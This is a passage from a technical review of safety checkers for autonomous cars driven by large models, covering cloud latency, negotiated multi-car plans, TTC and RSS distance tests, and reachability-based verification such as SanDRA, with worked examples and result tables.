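If the large model runs outside the car, delay affects its plan as well as the information about the scene. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, calculated whether a nearby data centre could answer in time. They set a limit of 100 milliseconds for decisions that steer the car directly, because a system making those decisions replans ten times a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time. Their figures come from a mathematical model of networks and 2025 hardware, partly calibrated on NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, and not from road measurements.

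If the car processes its camera images first and uploads the results, the data centre needs about 1 millisecond to run a small learned planner, 58 for a vision-language model and 145 for a vision-language-action model. The vision-language-action model misses the limit even on a perfect network. Most of the time is spent generating the output piece by piece, because the processor has to reread the model's weights for each piece. Parsa and colleagues expect faster memory to bring the total below 100 milliseconds in 2027, excluding network delays. They add that more compact weights, or a model that produces its whole path at once, could achieve this years earlier.

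Slower planning decisions could have a limit of 300 milliseconds. In 2026, a vision-language-action model can meet this limit in 293 of 432 modelled combinations of network, traffic and division of work between car and cloud, compared with none at 100 milliseconds. The longer limit is acceptable only if the car carries a controller that can react within 100 milliseconds by itself.

A faster model would not remove the need for that controller. Parsa and colleagues require the network to stay within its share of the time in all but one of 100,000 planning cycles, which at ten cycles a second still permits one late answer about every 2.8 hours of driving. In the New York case study, 5G also could not carry the uploads of processed images if automated cars made up more than about 9% of registered vehicles and 45% of them were on the road at once.

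Ma and colleagues ran a real cloud model, GPT-5-mini, with a simulated car in CARLA. The model only advises on manoeuvres such as a lane change, and the car decides whether to accept. The car discards lane-change advice more than five seconds old and other advice more than two seconds old. It also rejects advice if the model's stated confidence is below 0.60, although nobody has calibrated that number against how often the model is right. Just before a lane change, the car confirms that the target lane exists, runs in the same direction and is clear for 20 m ahead and 10 m behind. This final check matters most for old advice, because at the test speed of 11 m/s the car can travel 55 m in five seconds.

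No collisions occurred in the main comparison of 120 runs. Without the cloud, the car completed 30 of 40 tasks. In the other ten, all at roadworks, it stopped safely but did not change lanes to get past. With cloud advice it completed all 40, whether it requested advice about every three seconds or mainly when the on-board software detected a new hazard. The second approach made 54% fewer requests.

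In a separate test at roadworks, Ma and colleagues compared a normal network with a bad one that added a second of delay and lost 10% of network traffic. With regular requests, the car got past in 18 of 20 runs on the normal network and 13 of 20 on the bad one, and its emergency brake intervened in 3 and 17 runs respectively. With selective requests, the brake intervened in 1 run on the normal network and 5 on the bad one, but lane changes took longer, averaging 11.2 seconds on the bad network compared with 7.5. Ma and colleagues warn that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean greater safety, partly because a car that stops too early and stays there also avoids them. The brake also had an unrealistic advantage because it took the positions of all obstacles directly from the simulator and so could not overlook one.

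Both studies keep the last safety check in the car, partly because of delay and the risk of a lost connection. If the checker and the fallback also ran in the cloud, a lost connection would cut the car off from them as well as from the model. Computing power is also a weak reason to move a simple checker out of the car, since Parsa and colleagues allow only 3 milliseconds in total for the safety checks, final trajectory processing and the command to the actuators. They recommend that regulators require an on-board fallback in any car that depends on the cloud.

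### Plans that several cars negotiate

Connected cars can also agree on a plan. In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models in nearby cars negotiate when the cars' broadcast paths conflict, for example over which car goes first at a junction. After each round, an evaluator in one of the cars summarises what each car has agreed to do. Each car's planner turns its part into waypoints and broadcasts them. The evaluator then uses a formula to score the waypoints for safety and efficiency, while a language model judges whether the cars agree. Poor scores go back to the negotiators as criticism for the next round.

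Liu and colleagues' system is one of the few published systems that test a jointly negotiated plan before the cars execute it. The safety score gives the cars feedback but cannot veto a plan, because the negotiation ends once the evaluator finds that the cars agree. The score also depends on every car broadcasting its path correctly. Liu and colleagues report an 11% higher success rate than existing methods across simulated scenarios with conflicting routes, but this figure is for the whole driving system and does not measure how many unsafe agreements the evaluator caught.

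Tests of checkers that use V2X data also appear to be rare. Gao and colleagues tested the screening of messages, and Ma and colleagues checked advice from the cloud against conditions in the simulator, but neither study measured missed detections or false alarms for a checker with V2X data. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) calls the use of language messages in safety-critical driving "largely unexplored". A later survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), predicts that large models will act as advisers alongside conventional safety filters, and warns that a negotiation can be readable without being certified as safe.

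Until such tests exist, it is safer for each car to check its own part of a joint plan against its own sensor data and to be able to reject the plan. A plan that sets which of two cars crosses a junction first may not account for a cyclist between them, who does not exchange messages with either car.

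## Collision tests with fixed thresholds

Given a trajectory and the positions and speeds of other road users, a checker can calculate how close the plan comes to a collision. Checkers commonly test for overlapping vehicle outlines, a short time to collision (TTC), departure from the drivable area, and gaps below the minimum distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each test compares a calculated value with a fixed limit. All except the drivable-area test depend on an assumption about what other road users will do next.

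### Predicting the other road users

The simplest assumption is that each road user keeps a constant velocity, so the checker multiplies that velocity by the time and adds the result to the present position. This needs no map or training data and works well over short times. But if a car brakes at 4 m/s², its predicted position is 2 m too far ahead after one second and 8 m too far after two, because the error grows with the square of the time. On a bend, the checker predicts that an oncoming car will continue straight into the ego vehicle's lane, which can cause a false alarm. Predicting that cars follow the lanes on a map avoids that mistake but misses a driver who leaves the lane.

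Learned forecasts come from models trained on traffic data. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how the scene will develop after a given action. A language model proposes a type of action with several variants, and the world model simulates each variant for a short time. A safety scorer then picks the safest variant, and the language model receives feedback for its next decision.

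A learned forecast can predict that a car will slow down for a junction, which a constant-velocity forecast cannot. It is less reliable for behaviour that was rare in its training data. The result of the check also depends on which of the predicted futures are tested. If the forecast gives a 95% chance that the car ahead keeps going and a 5% chance that it brakes hard, a checker that tests only the likelier future can accept a plan with a 5% chance of a crash.

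A checker can instead assume that other road users make the worst movement within stated limits. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that this removes the need to estimate their intentions. RSS computes the worst case with a short formula, while *SanDRA* (2025) tests a language model's decisions with reachability analysis, which covers every movement its assumptions allow.

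### Overlap and the drivable area

The overlap test uses the trajectory, the size and heading of each vehicle, and a predicted position for every road user at each time step. The checker represents the vehicles as rectangles and tests whether any of them touches the ego vehicle. Two rectangles are apart if a straight line fits between them, and the checker only has to try lines parallel to their sides. The limit is zero overlap, often with a margin around each rectangle, because the checker would otherwise accept a plan that passes a cyclist with 5 cm to spare.

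A collision test that checks positions only at set time steps can miss a crash between two steps. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, cross at right angles at 20 m/s. Each car needs (4.5 + 1.8) / 20 = 0.32 seconds to clear the other's path, so their outlines overlap for no longer than that. A checker that tests positions every 0.5 seconds could miss the overlap because the cars are apart at the steps before and after it.

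The test also misses anything that happens after the prediction ends. In the running example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, and plans to hold its speed. If both cars hold their speed, the gap is still 30 m after two seconds, so a checker that looks two seconds ahead accepts the plan.

The drivable-area test checks that every corner of the ego vehicle stays inside the road surface at every step. The road surface comes from a map or the cameras. Testing only the centre of the car can miss a corner that is off the road. If the same car is turned 10 degrees from the direction of the road, its corners reach 1.28 m to each side of its centre, so when the centre is 1 m inside the road edge, one corner is 0.28 m outside.

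Because this test ignores other road users, a plan can pass it and still hit someone. The oncoming lane is also drivable, so the checker needs lane directions to reject a plan that uses it. At roadworks, an outdated map can make the checker accept a path through a closed lane and reject the temporary lane beside it. A strict limit would also block a swerve onto a grass verge to avoid a crash.

### Time to collision

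For a car ahead in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

TTC = 40 / (20 − 15) = 8 s

The systems described earlier treat values below 1.5 seconds as dangerous, and KoMA gives a full score only to values above 3 seconds. The plan to hold speed easily meets both limits.

Time to collision (TTC) gives no warning when one car closely follows another at the same speed. If both travel at 20 m/s with 5 m between them, the difference in speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. The rear car would still have almost no time to react if the front car braked hard.

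In the running example, TTC and the overlap test are the same calculation. The plan keeps the ego vehicle's speed constant and the prediction keeps the other car's speed constant, so an overlap occurs within two seconds exactly when the TTC is below two seconds. A plan that passes both tests is therefore no safer than a plan that passes one.

A TTC limit would have to exceed 8 seconds to reject this plan, but even a 2-second limit can cause harmful false alarms. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an emergency brake to a fine-tuned version of LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model with seven billion parameters. The brake came on whenever the TTC fell below 2 seconds. In tests on 16 CARLA routes, each run five times, the average driving score fell from 32.5 without the brake to 22.0 with it, out of 100, and the share of the route completed fell from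 44.9% to 33.7%. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly, until the simulator ended the run because the car had been stuck for too long.

The brake also lowered the infraction score, which is 1 for a drive without collisions or traffic violations, from 0.754 to 0.658, so it did not make the driving safer. A checker can therefore make a language model's driving worse. LMDrive is an old and fairly weak driver, and the team tested only one limit, so a better-designed TTC brake might do less harm.

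### The RSS distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driving-systems company Mobileye. They wanted a rule that did not depend on test mileage. They estimated that showing a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A rule outside the planner avoids this problem, which is useful if developers keep updating a large model.

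No rule can prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this aim on the duty of care in law and express it in five rules: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

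The first rule leads to a formula for the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

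In the running example, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the possible acceleration is 2 m/s². The ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the car ahead at 8 m/s² or less.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel at the current speed before braking | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating in that time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) | Ego vehicle's braking distance | 21² / 8 | 55.1 m |
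| v_f² / (2 b_max) | Braking distance of the car ahead, subtracted | 15² / 16 | 14.1 m |

The required distance is 51.3 m and the actual gap is 40 m, so the plan to hold speed fails by 11.3 m. It would fail even if the checker assumed that the ego vehicle would not accelerate before braking, because the required distance would be 45.9 m.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The car may accelerate at no more than a during the reaction time, then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

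The proof holds only if the response begins as soon as the gap becomes too short, so it does not cover a car that has already come within 40 m without responding. Braking can still restore a safe gap. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car keeps its speed, the gap is long enough again after about 0.6 seconds, when the ego vehicle is travelling at 17.5 m/s.

RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance, which allows for both cars drifting towards each other before they correct. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation is dangerous only if both the sideways distance and the distance along the road are too short. A lorry in the next lane therefore doesn't force the car to brake just by being alongside. For oncoming traffic, the formula adds the stopping distances of both vehicles. Two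 cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need 131 m between them if both react and brake like the ego vehicle in the example. The checker can test each road user separately and apply the strictest result, which keeps the calculation fast in heavy traffic.

### Why the tests disagree

The tests reach different verdicts on the same plan because they assume different behaviour by the car ahead.

| Test | Assumption about the car ahead | Result | Verdict |
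|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within 2 s | Keeps its speed | 30 m gap after 2 s | Pass |
| TTC of at least 2 s | Keeps its speed | 8 s | Pass |
| RSS distance | May brake at up to 8 m/s² | 51.3 m needed, 40 m available | Fail |

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 1.9 seconds and 14 m. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). Braking at 4.6 m/s² would have prevented the crash, and most cars can brake harder than that on dry asphalt. The rejection therefore depends on how hard the ego vehicle can reliably brake, as well as on what the other driver might do.

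Error rates for different checkers are comparable only if they use the same definition of a false alarm. Drivers rarely brake at 8 m/s², so most rejections that assume such braking are false alarms if judged by what happens afterwards, but correct if judged by whether the car could still have stopped in an emergency.

### Choosing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time in the running example.

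| Changed assumption | Required distance | Verdict at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 m | Reject |
| Reaction time of 1 s | 67.4 m | Reject |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 54.1 m | Reject |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 37.3 m | Accept |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32.9 m | Accept |

A checker that assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s² causes fewer false alarms, but it can accept a plan that ends in the crash described above if that car brakes at 8 m/s². It can also accept an unsafe plan if it assumes the ego vehicle can brake harder than a slippery road allows.

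Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the formula allowed for unlimited braking by the car ahead, the ego vehicle would have to treat every moving car as stationary. In the example, it would need a gap of 65.4 m, at which traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

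The standards body IEEE addressed these assumptions in IEEE 2846, an April 2022 standard for models of safe driving, including checkers on board the car. A presentation of the draft (IEEE, 2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For several traffic situations, the draft lists the movements a model must account for. When the ego vehicle follows another car, for example, the model must include an assumed maximum for how hard that car can brake.

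The draft uses a symbol for this maximum without giving a value. The presentation cites German rules, which let a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value, the example requires 54.1 m. A maximum speed for pedestrians is harder to choose. A literature review that accompanied the draft found maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking and 12.4 m/s for running. At those speeds, a pedestrian would cover 3.6 m or 24.8 m in two seconds. A checker that allowed for the running speed everywhere would stop the car for people standing well back from the road.

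*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows how developers can find threshold values by extracting limits for four traffic situations from recorded driving and measuring how often such behaviour occurs. IEEE 3321-2024 is a guide to choosing and validating the values. A limit based on recordings still has to leave out some rare behaviour, or the most extreme driver in the data would set it. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Intel Fellow Weast says of the work on the standard, "We had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety."

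IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the IEEE working group's page.

### RSS as a runtime rule

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested RSS as a rule that overrides small learned planners, which chose whether to speed up, slow down, change lane or do nothing. The rule replaced the planner's choice with "slow down" whenever the gap was shorter than the RSS distance. In the three-lane tests, it could also move the car to a free lane on the right.

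The planners, none of which was a large model, crashed in 210 of 400 runs without enforcement and in 1 of 800 with one version of enforcement. But 200 of the 210 crashes came from planners that the testers had trained to crash. The ordinary planners crashed in only 10 of 200 runs without enforcement, all on the three-lane road, so the reduction for them was much smaller.

The one crash with enforcement resulted from missing information. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and at first all four were in other lanes. It reported the car in the ego vehicle's own lane too late for a system that made one decision per second. Fifty further runs with two decisions per second produced no crash.

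In the single-lane tests with one decision per second, the ordinary planner covered an average of 0.97 km in 100 seconds without crashing. RSS reduced this to 0.89 km and changed 21% of the planner's decisions. A stricter rule, which always treated the ego vehicle as moving at top speed and the car ahead as stationary, reduced the distance to 0.08 km, partly because the planner slowed to a stop by itself once the other car was out of range. With two decisions per second, RSS reduced the distance only from 0.99 km to 0.98 km, because a shorter reaction time reduces the required following distance.

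### Too cautious in traffic, too trusting of the brakes

The main practical objection to RSS is that it requires long gaps in dense traffic. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the example's assumptions require a gap of 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. A lane with this spacing would carry around 1,600 cars an hour, whereas a busy motorway lane can carry 2,000 or more. Other drivers may also move into the gap, which makes it too short and forces the car to brake.

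*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) responds that the formula should assume the braking of an ordinary driver. If it assumed the strongest brakes on the road, cars would always have to leave enough room for a racing car ahead. The ego vehicle can also shorten the required gap by planning to brake harder. With braking at 6 m/s², the gap at a speed of 20 m/s falls from 40.4 m to 22 m, which would allow about 2,700 cars an hour. Passengers would feel the harder braking only in an emergency, but a driver close behind might not stop in time. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to other braking patterns while keeping its mathematical guarantees, which hold when all road users follow the rules.

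Shorter gaps make a wrong assumption about the brakes more dangerous. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a flat, dry road. Using the icy value everywhere would produce a car that people would not want to ride in. Road conditions can also differ between two cars. Suppose the ego vehicle is on packed snow and can brake at only 2 m/s². The required gap in this example is 64 m if the car ahead can also brake at only 2 m/s², but 106 m if that car has reached dry asphalt and can brake at 8 m/s². The paper proposes a new distance equation for cases that the original formula leaves out.

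Hoffmann and colleagues, citing earlier work by Sidorenko and others, report that the formula can also give too short a distance if the ego vehicle has better brakes than the car ahead. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² but the car ahead at 4 m/s². The original formula gives a required distance of zero because the ego vehicle needs less room to stop. But the car ahead starts braking first, and the gap shrinks by 1.9 m before the ego vehicle has slowed to the same speed. If the gap was 1 m, the cars collide while both are still moving. Sidorenko and others derived separate formulas for the two cases.

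Hoffmann and colleagues' system estimates how soon a protective mechanism in the ego vehicle will limit its brakes. It adjusts the RSS values before that happens, so that the vehicle can widen the gap while it still has full braking power. In their example, a drop in available deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s² would increase the required distance from 51.3 m to 69.7 m.

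## Testing a manoeuvre against every assumed movement of other traffic

The RSS formula compares the ego vehicle with one other vehicle at a time. A lane change at a busy junction involves several road users, and each can brake, speed up or turn. Reachability analysis handles such a scene by computing sets of possible states instead of single predicted paths. A vehicle's reachable set contains every state (here, a combination of position and speed) that it can reach within a given time under stated limits on its motion.

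### Removing the places where others could be

The checker first computes every place that other road users could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. It then computes the states that the ego vehicle can reach while carrying out the proposed manoeuvre, and removes those in which the vehicle would overlap one of those places at that moment. If no states remain at some moment, every way of carrying out the manoeuvre risks a collision, so the checker rejects the manoeuvre.

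In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. Suppose "hold speed" allows the ego vehicle to speed up or slow down at up to 0.2 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s² but cannot reverse. The table gives distances from the starting position of the ego vehicle's front bumper.

| Time | Where the ego vehicle's front can be | Nearest possible rear of the car ahead | What remains |
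|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 19.9 to 20.1 m | 51.0 m | Everything |
| 2 s | 39.6 to 40.4 m | 54.1 m | Everything |
| 2.7 s | 53.3 to 54.7 m | 54.1 m | Part |
| 3 s | 59.1 to 60.9 m | 54.1 m | Nothing |

The plan fails if the checker looks three seconds ahead but, as in the overlap test, passes if it looks only two seconds ahead.

This approach predates large models. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated it in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their guarantee covered only the uncertainties and behaviours they had modelled.

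### Likely movements and permitted movements

A most-likely prediction gives each road user a single path, such as continuing at the same speed, while a set-based prediction gives a region that contains every movement within the stated limits. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici chose sets over probabilities because sets can be used to prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free, as long as the sets' assumptions hold, whereas a probability distribution can only be used to estimate the risk of a collision.

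*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) begins with a simple model in which a road user can accelerate in any direction up to a limit. A car travelling at a constant 15 m/s would be 30 m ahead after two seconds. If it could accelerate at up to 8 m/s², it could be anywhere within ½ × 8 × 2² = 16 m of that point. The radius of this circle is 4 m after one second and 36 m after three, by which time much of the circle lies off the road.

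Koschi and Althoff therefore compute further sets from other limits, such as staying on the road or respecting priority at junctions, and keep only the area that all the sets share. Each set contains every acceptable movement, so the shared area does too. Leaving out a traffic rule makes the area larger than necessary, but it still contains them all. The calculation is fast enough to repeat 50 times a second.

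*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same idea to a road with a no-passing sign. It computes all the space another car could occupy, then removes the movements that would break the rule. This makes room for the ego vehicle, but only if the other driver obeys the sign.

Large sets can block so many manoeuvres that the car has no acceptable plan left. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) narrows them by estimating how the other driver is behaving. In its tests, 89.13% of 1,500 predicted sets were correct. All were correct for the first two time steps, but only 76.67% were correct at the tenth. Errors occurred mainly when the other vehicle began a new manoeuvre. The paper describes these errors as not critical, because the method updates its prediction before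 the later steps arrive. However, because the sets sometimes miss the vehicle, they cannot be used to prove that a manoeuvre is safe.

### From a ranked answer to a formula

*SanDRA*, from the Technical University of Munich, uses both kinds of prediction to test a language model's decisions. Software describes the scene to the model in template sentences, including the road type, the weather, the ego vehicle's motion, and the lane, distance and speed of each relevant vehicle. It also lists the actions the road allows, so the model should not propose moving into a nonexistent lane. The model returns a ranked list, usually of three pairs, each combining a longitudinal action (along the road) with a lateral one (across it).

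The checker translates each action into temporal logic, a notation for stating when conditions hold. G means a condition holds at every step up to the horizon. FG means it becomes true at some step and stays true until the horizon. In the table, a is the ego vehicle's acceleration in m/s².

| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | Speed stays nearly constant |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout |
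| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout |
| Stop | FG(standstill) | The car comes to rest and stays there |
| Follow lane | G(in current lane) | The car never leaves its lane |
| Left or right lane | FG(in adjacent lane) | The car reaches the other lane and stays in it |

Under the paper's lane conditions, a car is in a lane if any part of it overlaps that lane. A car that straddles the line therefore satisfies "follow lane" and can satisfy "left lane" at the same time.

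The checker joins each pair of action formulas with three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and do not exceed the speed limit. The safe distance resembles the RSS distance but does not allow for acceleration during the reaction time. With the paper's values, which are a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 12 m/s² for the car ahead, the running example requires

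20 × 0.4 + 20² / (2 × 6) − 15² / (2 × 12) = 32.0 m

The 40 m gap is long enough at first, but G requires the rule to hold at every step. If both cars keep their speed, the gap falls below 32 m after about 1.6 seconds, so "hold speed" fails a check that covers the next three seconds.

For each pair in turn, the checker computes the ego vehicle's reachable set and removes the states that overlap with other road users or break the combined formula. The full method uses set-based predictions to determine which places are forbidden, and most-likely paths to test traffic rules that involve other vehicles. The checker accepts the first pair that leaves at least one state at every step. The controller can then execute the pair directly, or a trajectory planner can search for a path within the remaining states. If no pair passes or the model does not respond in time, the car executes a fail-safe plan.

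Similar formulas can describe a junction that coordinates connected cars. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) writes the junction's rules in temporal logic and uses another form of reachability analysis to verify that vehicles can follow them. In its example, two vehicles pass through a T-junction.

### "Drive faster" at a junction

The *SanDRA* team works through a case in which a car approaches a German junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), already slowing at 2.1 m/s². There is a lane to its right, and the user's command is "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked three pairs:

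1. accelerate and move to the right lane
2. keep speed and move to the right lane
3. decelerate and stay in the lane

The checker looked 2.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. For the first pair, the reachable set was very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, because the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered all of it. With a horizon of 2.3 seconds, the checker would have accepted this pair. The reachable set for the second pair was also empty because of collisions.

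The third pair left enough drivable states for a planner to find a trajectory. The pair also passed when the checker replaced the most-likely paths with set-based predictions. But when the checker added the three traffic rules, no drivable states remained. The car was going too fast to brake smoothly and still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. It could not keep the safe distance without breaking the rule against unnecessary braking, so the system activated the fail-safe plan and stopped the car.

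Ranking the rules could resolve such a conflict. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ranking clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane. If keeping a safe distance ranked above braking smoothly, the checker could accept firm braking that restores the gap. *SanDRA* treats both rules as equally binding, although it counts abrupt braking as justified once the fail-safe plan is running.

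### Results on 800 recorded scenes

The team tested the language models on 800 urban scenarios from MONA, a set of traffic recordings. In each scenario, software removed one vehicle at random and the model chose actions in its place. The test was open-loop, meaning that the chosen actions were not carried out and other drivers' responses to them could not be observed.

With GPT-4o, at least one of three proposals passed in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three driving styles (no instruction, aggressive and cautious). In the other cases, about two scenarios in 800, the car would have needed its fail-safe plan. The first proposal passed less often. The next table groups the results by what the recorded driver did, across the paper's test settings.

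| Recorded action | First proposal passed | One of three passed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept speed | 90.8% | 98.8% |
| Accelerated | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| Decelerated | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Stayed in lane | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| Moved to left lane | 83.9% | 98.2% |
| Moved to right lane | 74.3% | 97.1% |

Lane changes made up only about 13 of the 800 scenarios, so the last two rows are uncertain. After GPT-4o and the smaller model Qwen3 were fine-tuned on motorway recordings, more than 99% of each model's first proposals passed. Adding the traffic rules to the prompt only slightly changed how often the first proposal passed.

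"Safe" in these results means that *SanDRA*'s own checker accepted the action. No independent test established whether the accepted actions were safe or the rejected ones dangerous. The 99.8% therefore measures how often the model produced an action the checker would accept, not how many unsafe plans the checker caught.

The test was also fairly easy to pass. In the main setting, the checker covered only the next second of driving. It used the recorded paths of the other vehicles as its predictions, so the predictions were always correct. The team also left out the traffic rules, because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

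Some manoeuvres may have been rejected for reasons other than danger. A lane change passes only if the car reaches the new lane within the horizon, and the shortest horizon tested was 0.4 seconds. At the assumed sideways limit of 4 m/s², a car with no initial sideways speed can shift by only 0.3 m in that time. The team found that short horizons often left too little time to complete a lane change, which helps explain why longer horizons did not lower the pass rate.

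The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and Qwen3 took 0.67. The paper gives Qwen3's size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 0.8 billion in another, so it is unclear which version was timed. Checking all 12 combinations of actions in random order, without a language model, took longer than checking three proposals but less time than the language models took to answer. The checker could therefore have found an acceptable action by itself, and the language model helped by choosing one that suited the passenger and the situation.

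### Results in simulated traffic

In closed-loop tests, the simulator executes each decision, which changes the next scene. *SanDRA* compares GPT-4o plus the checker with DiLu, which has no such checker, in a highway simulator. Each setting had 30 runs, three from each of ten starting situations, and a full run lasted six seconds. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the share of time steps on which the car used its fail-safe action.

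| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | None |
| Most-likely paths, no traffic rules | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Most-likely paths, traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| Set-based prediction, no traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| Set-based prediction, traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

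The most-likely prediction assumed that other cars would keep their speed. A checker that used this prediction without traffic rules let through bad decisions that led the car to crash in five of 30 runs in lighter traffic, compared with two for DiLu. Set-based prediction prevented every collision, even without the rules. In lighter traffic, the car also travelled almost as far with set-based prediction as with DiLu, averaging 113.6 m per completed run compared with 116.5 m.

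Adding the traffic rules to the set-based version reduced that distance to 85.6 m. Many runs started with the cars closer together than the safe-distance rule allows, so the ego vehicle had to brake hard for the first few steps. Even this version followed all three rules on only about 20 or 21 of 30 steps.

The two set-based versions drove for a total of 18 minutes without a crash, which is too short a time to establish a low crash rate. The simulation must have paused while GPT-4o produced each decision, because the model needed several seconds per decision and the car received a new one every 0.2 seconds.

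### What the proof assumes about sensors and other drivers

Koschi and Althoff assume that the ego vehicle detects every road user within its field of view and that its measurement errors have a known upper bound. For hidden areas, they add phantom road users at the edges of the visible area, at every speed the assumptions allow. Suppose a building hides the part of a side road more than 30 m from a junction. A phantom car at that edge travelling at 50 km/h could reach the junction in 2.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle must be able to clear the junction or stop in time.

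*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used hidden road users of this kind in three junction scenarios. Its planner avoided every collision and still kept the car moving at a reasonable pace. But these phantoms cover only hidden areas, so they do not help when the perception software misses a pedestrian in plain view. *SanDRA*'s tests took all positions from recordings or the simulator, so they did not test what happens when perception misses a road user.

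The proof also holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. Koschi and Althoff's list includes maximum acceleration and speed, an allowance for speeding, and rules on reversing, lane direction and priority. If the ego vehicle observes a driver breaking one of these limits, the prediction can relax that limit for that driver. This change may come too late if a driver runs a red light just as the ego vehicle enters the junction.

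Like RSS, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. Such a guarantee does not protect passengers from a driver who breaks traffic rules.

### Why a non-empty set is not yet a safe path

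Computing an exact reachable set is usually infeasible, so checkers use an overapproximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. For other road users, this is cautious because the ego vehicle avoids more space than it needs to. For the ego vehicle, it is not cautious because the larger set can include states that the car cannot reach. If the ego vehicle's set is empty, no acceptable path exists under the assumptions, but a non-empty set does not guarantee that one exists.

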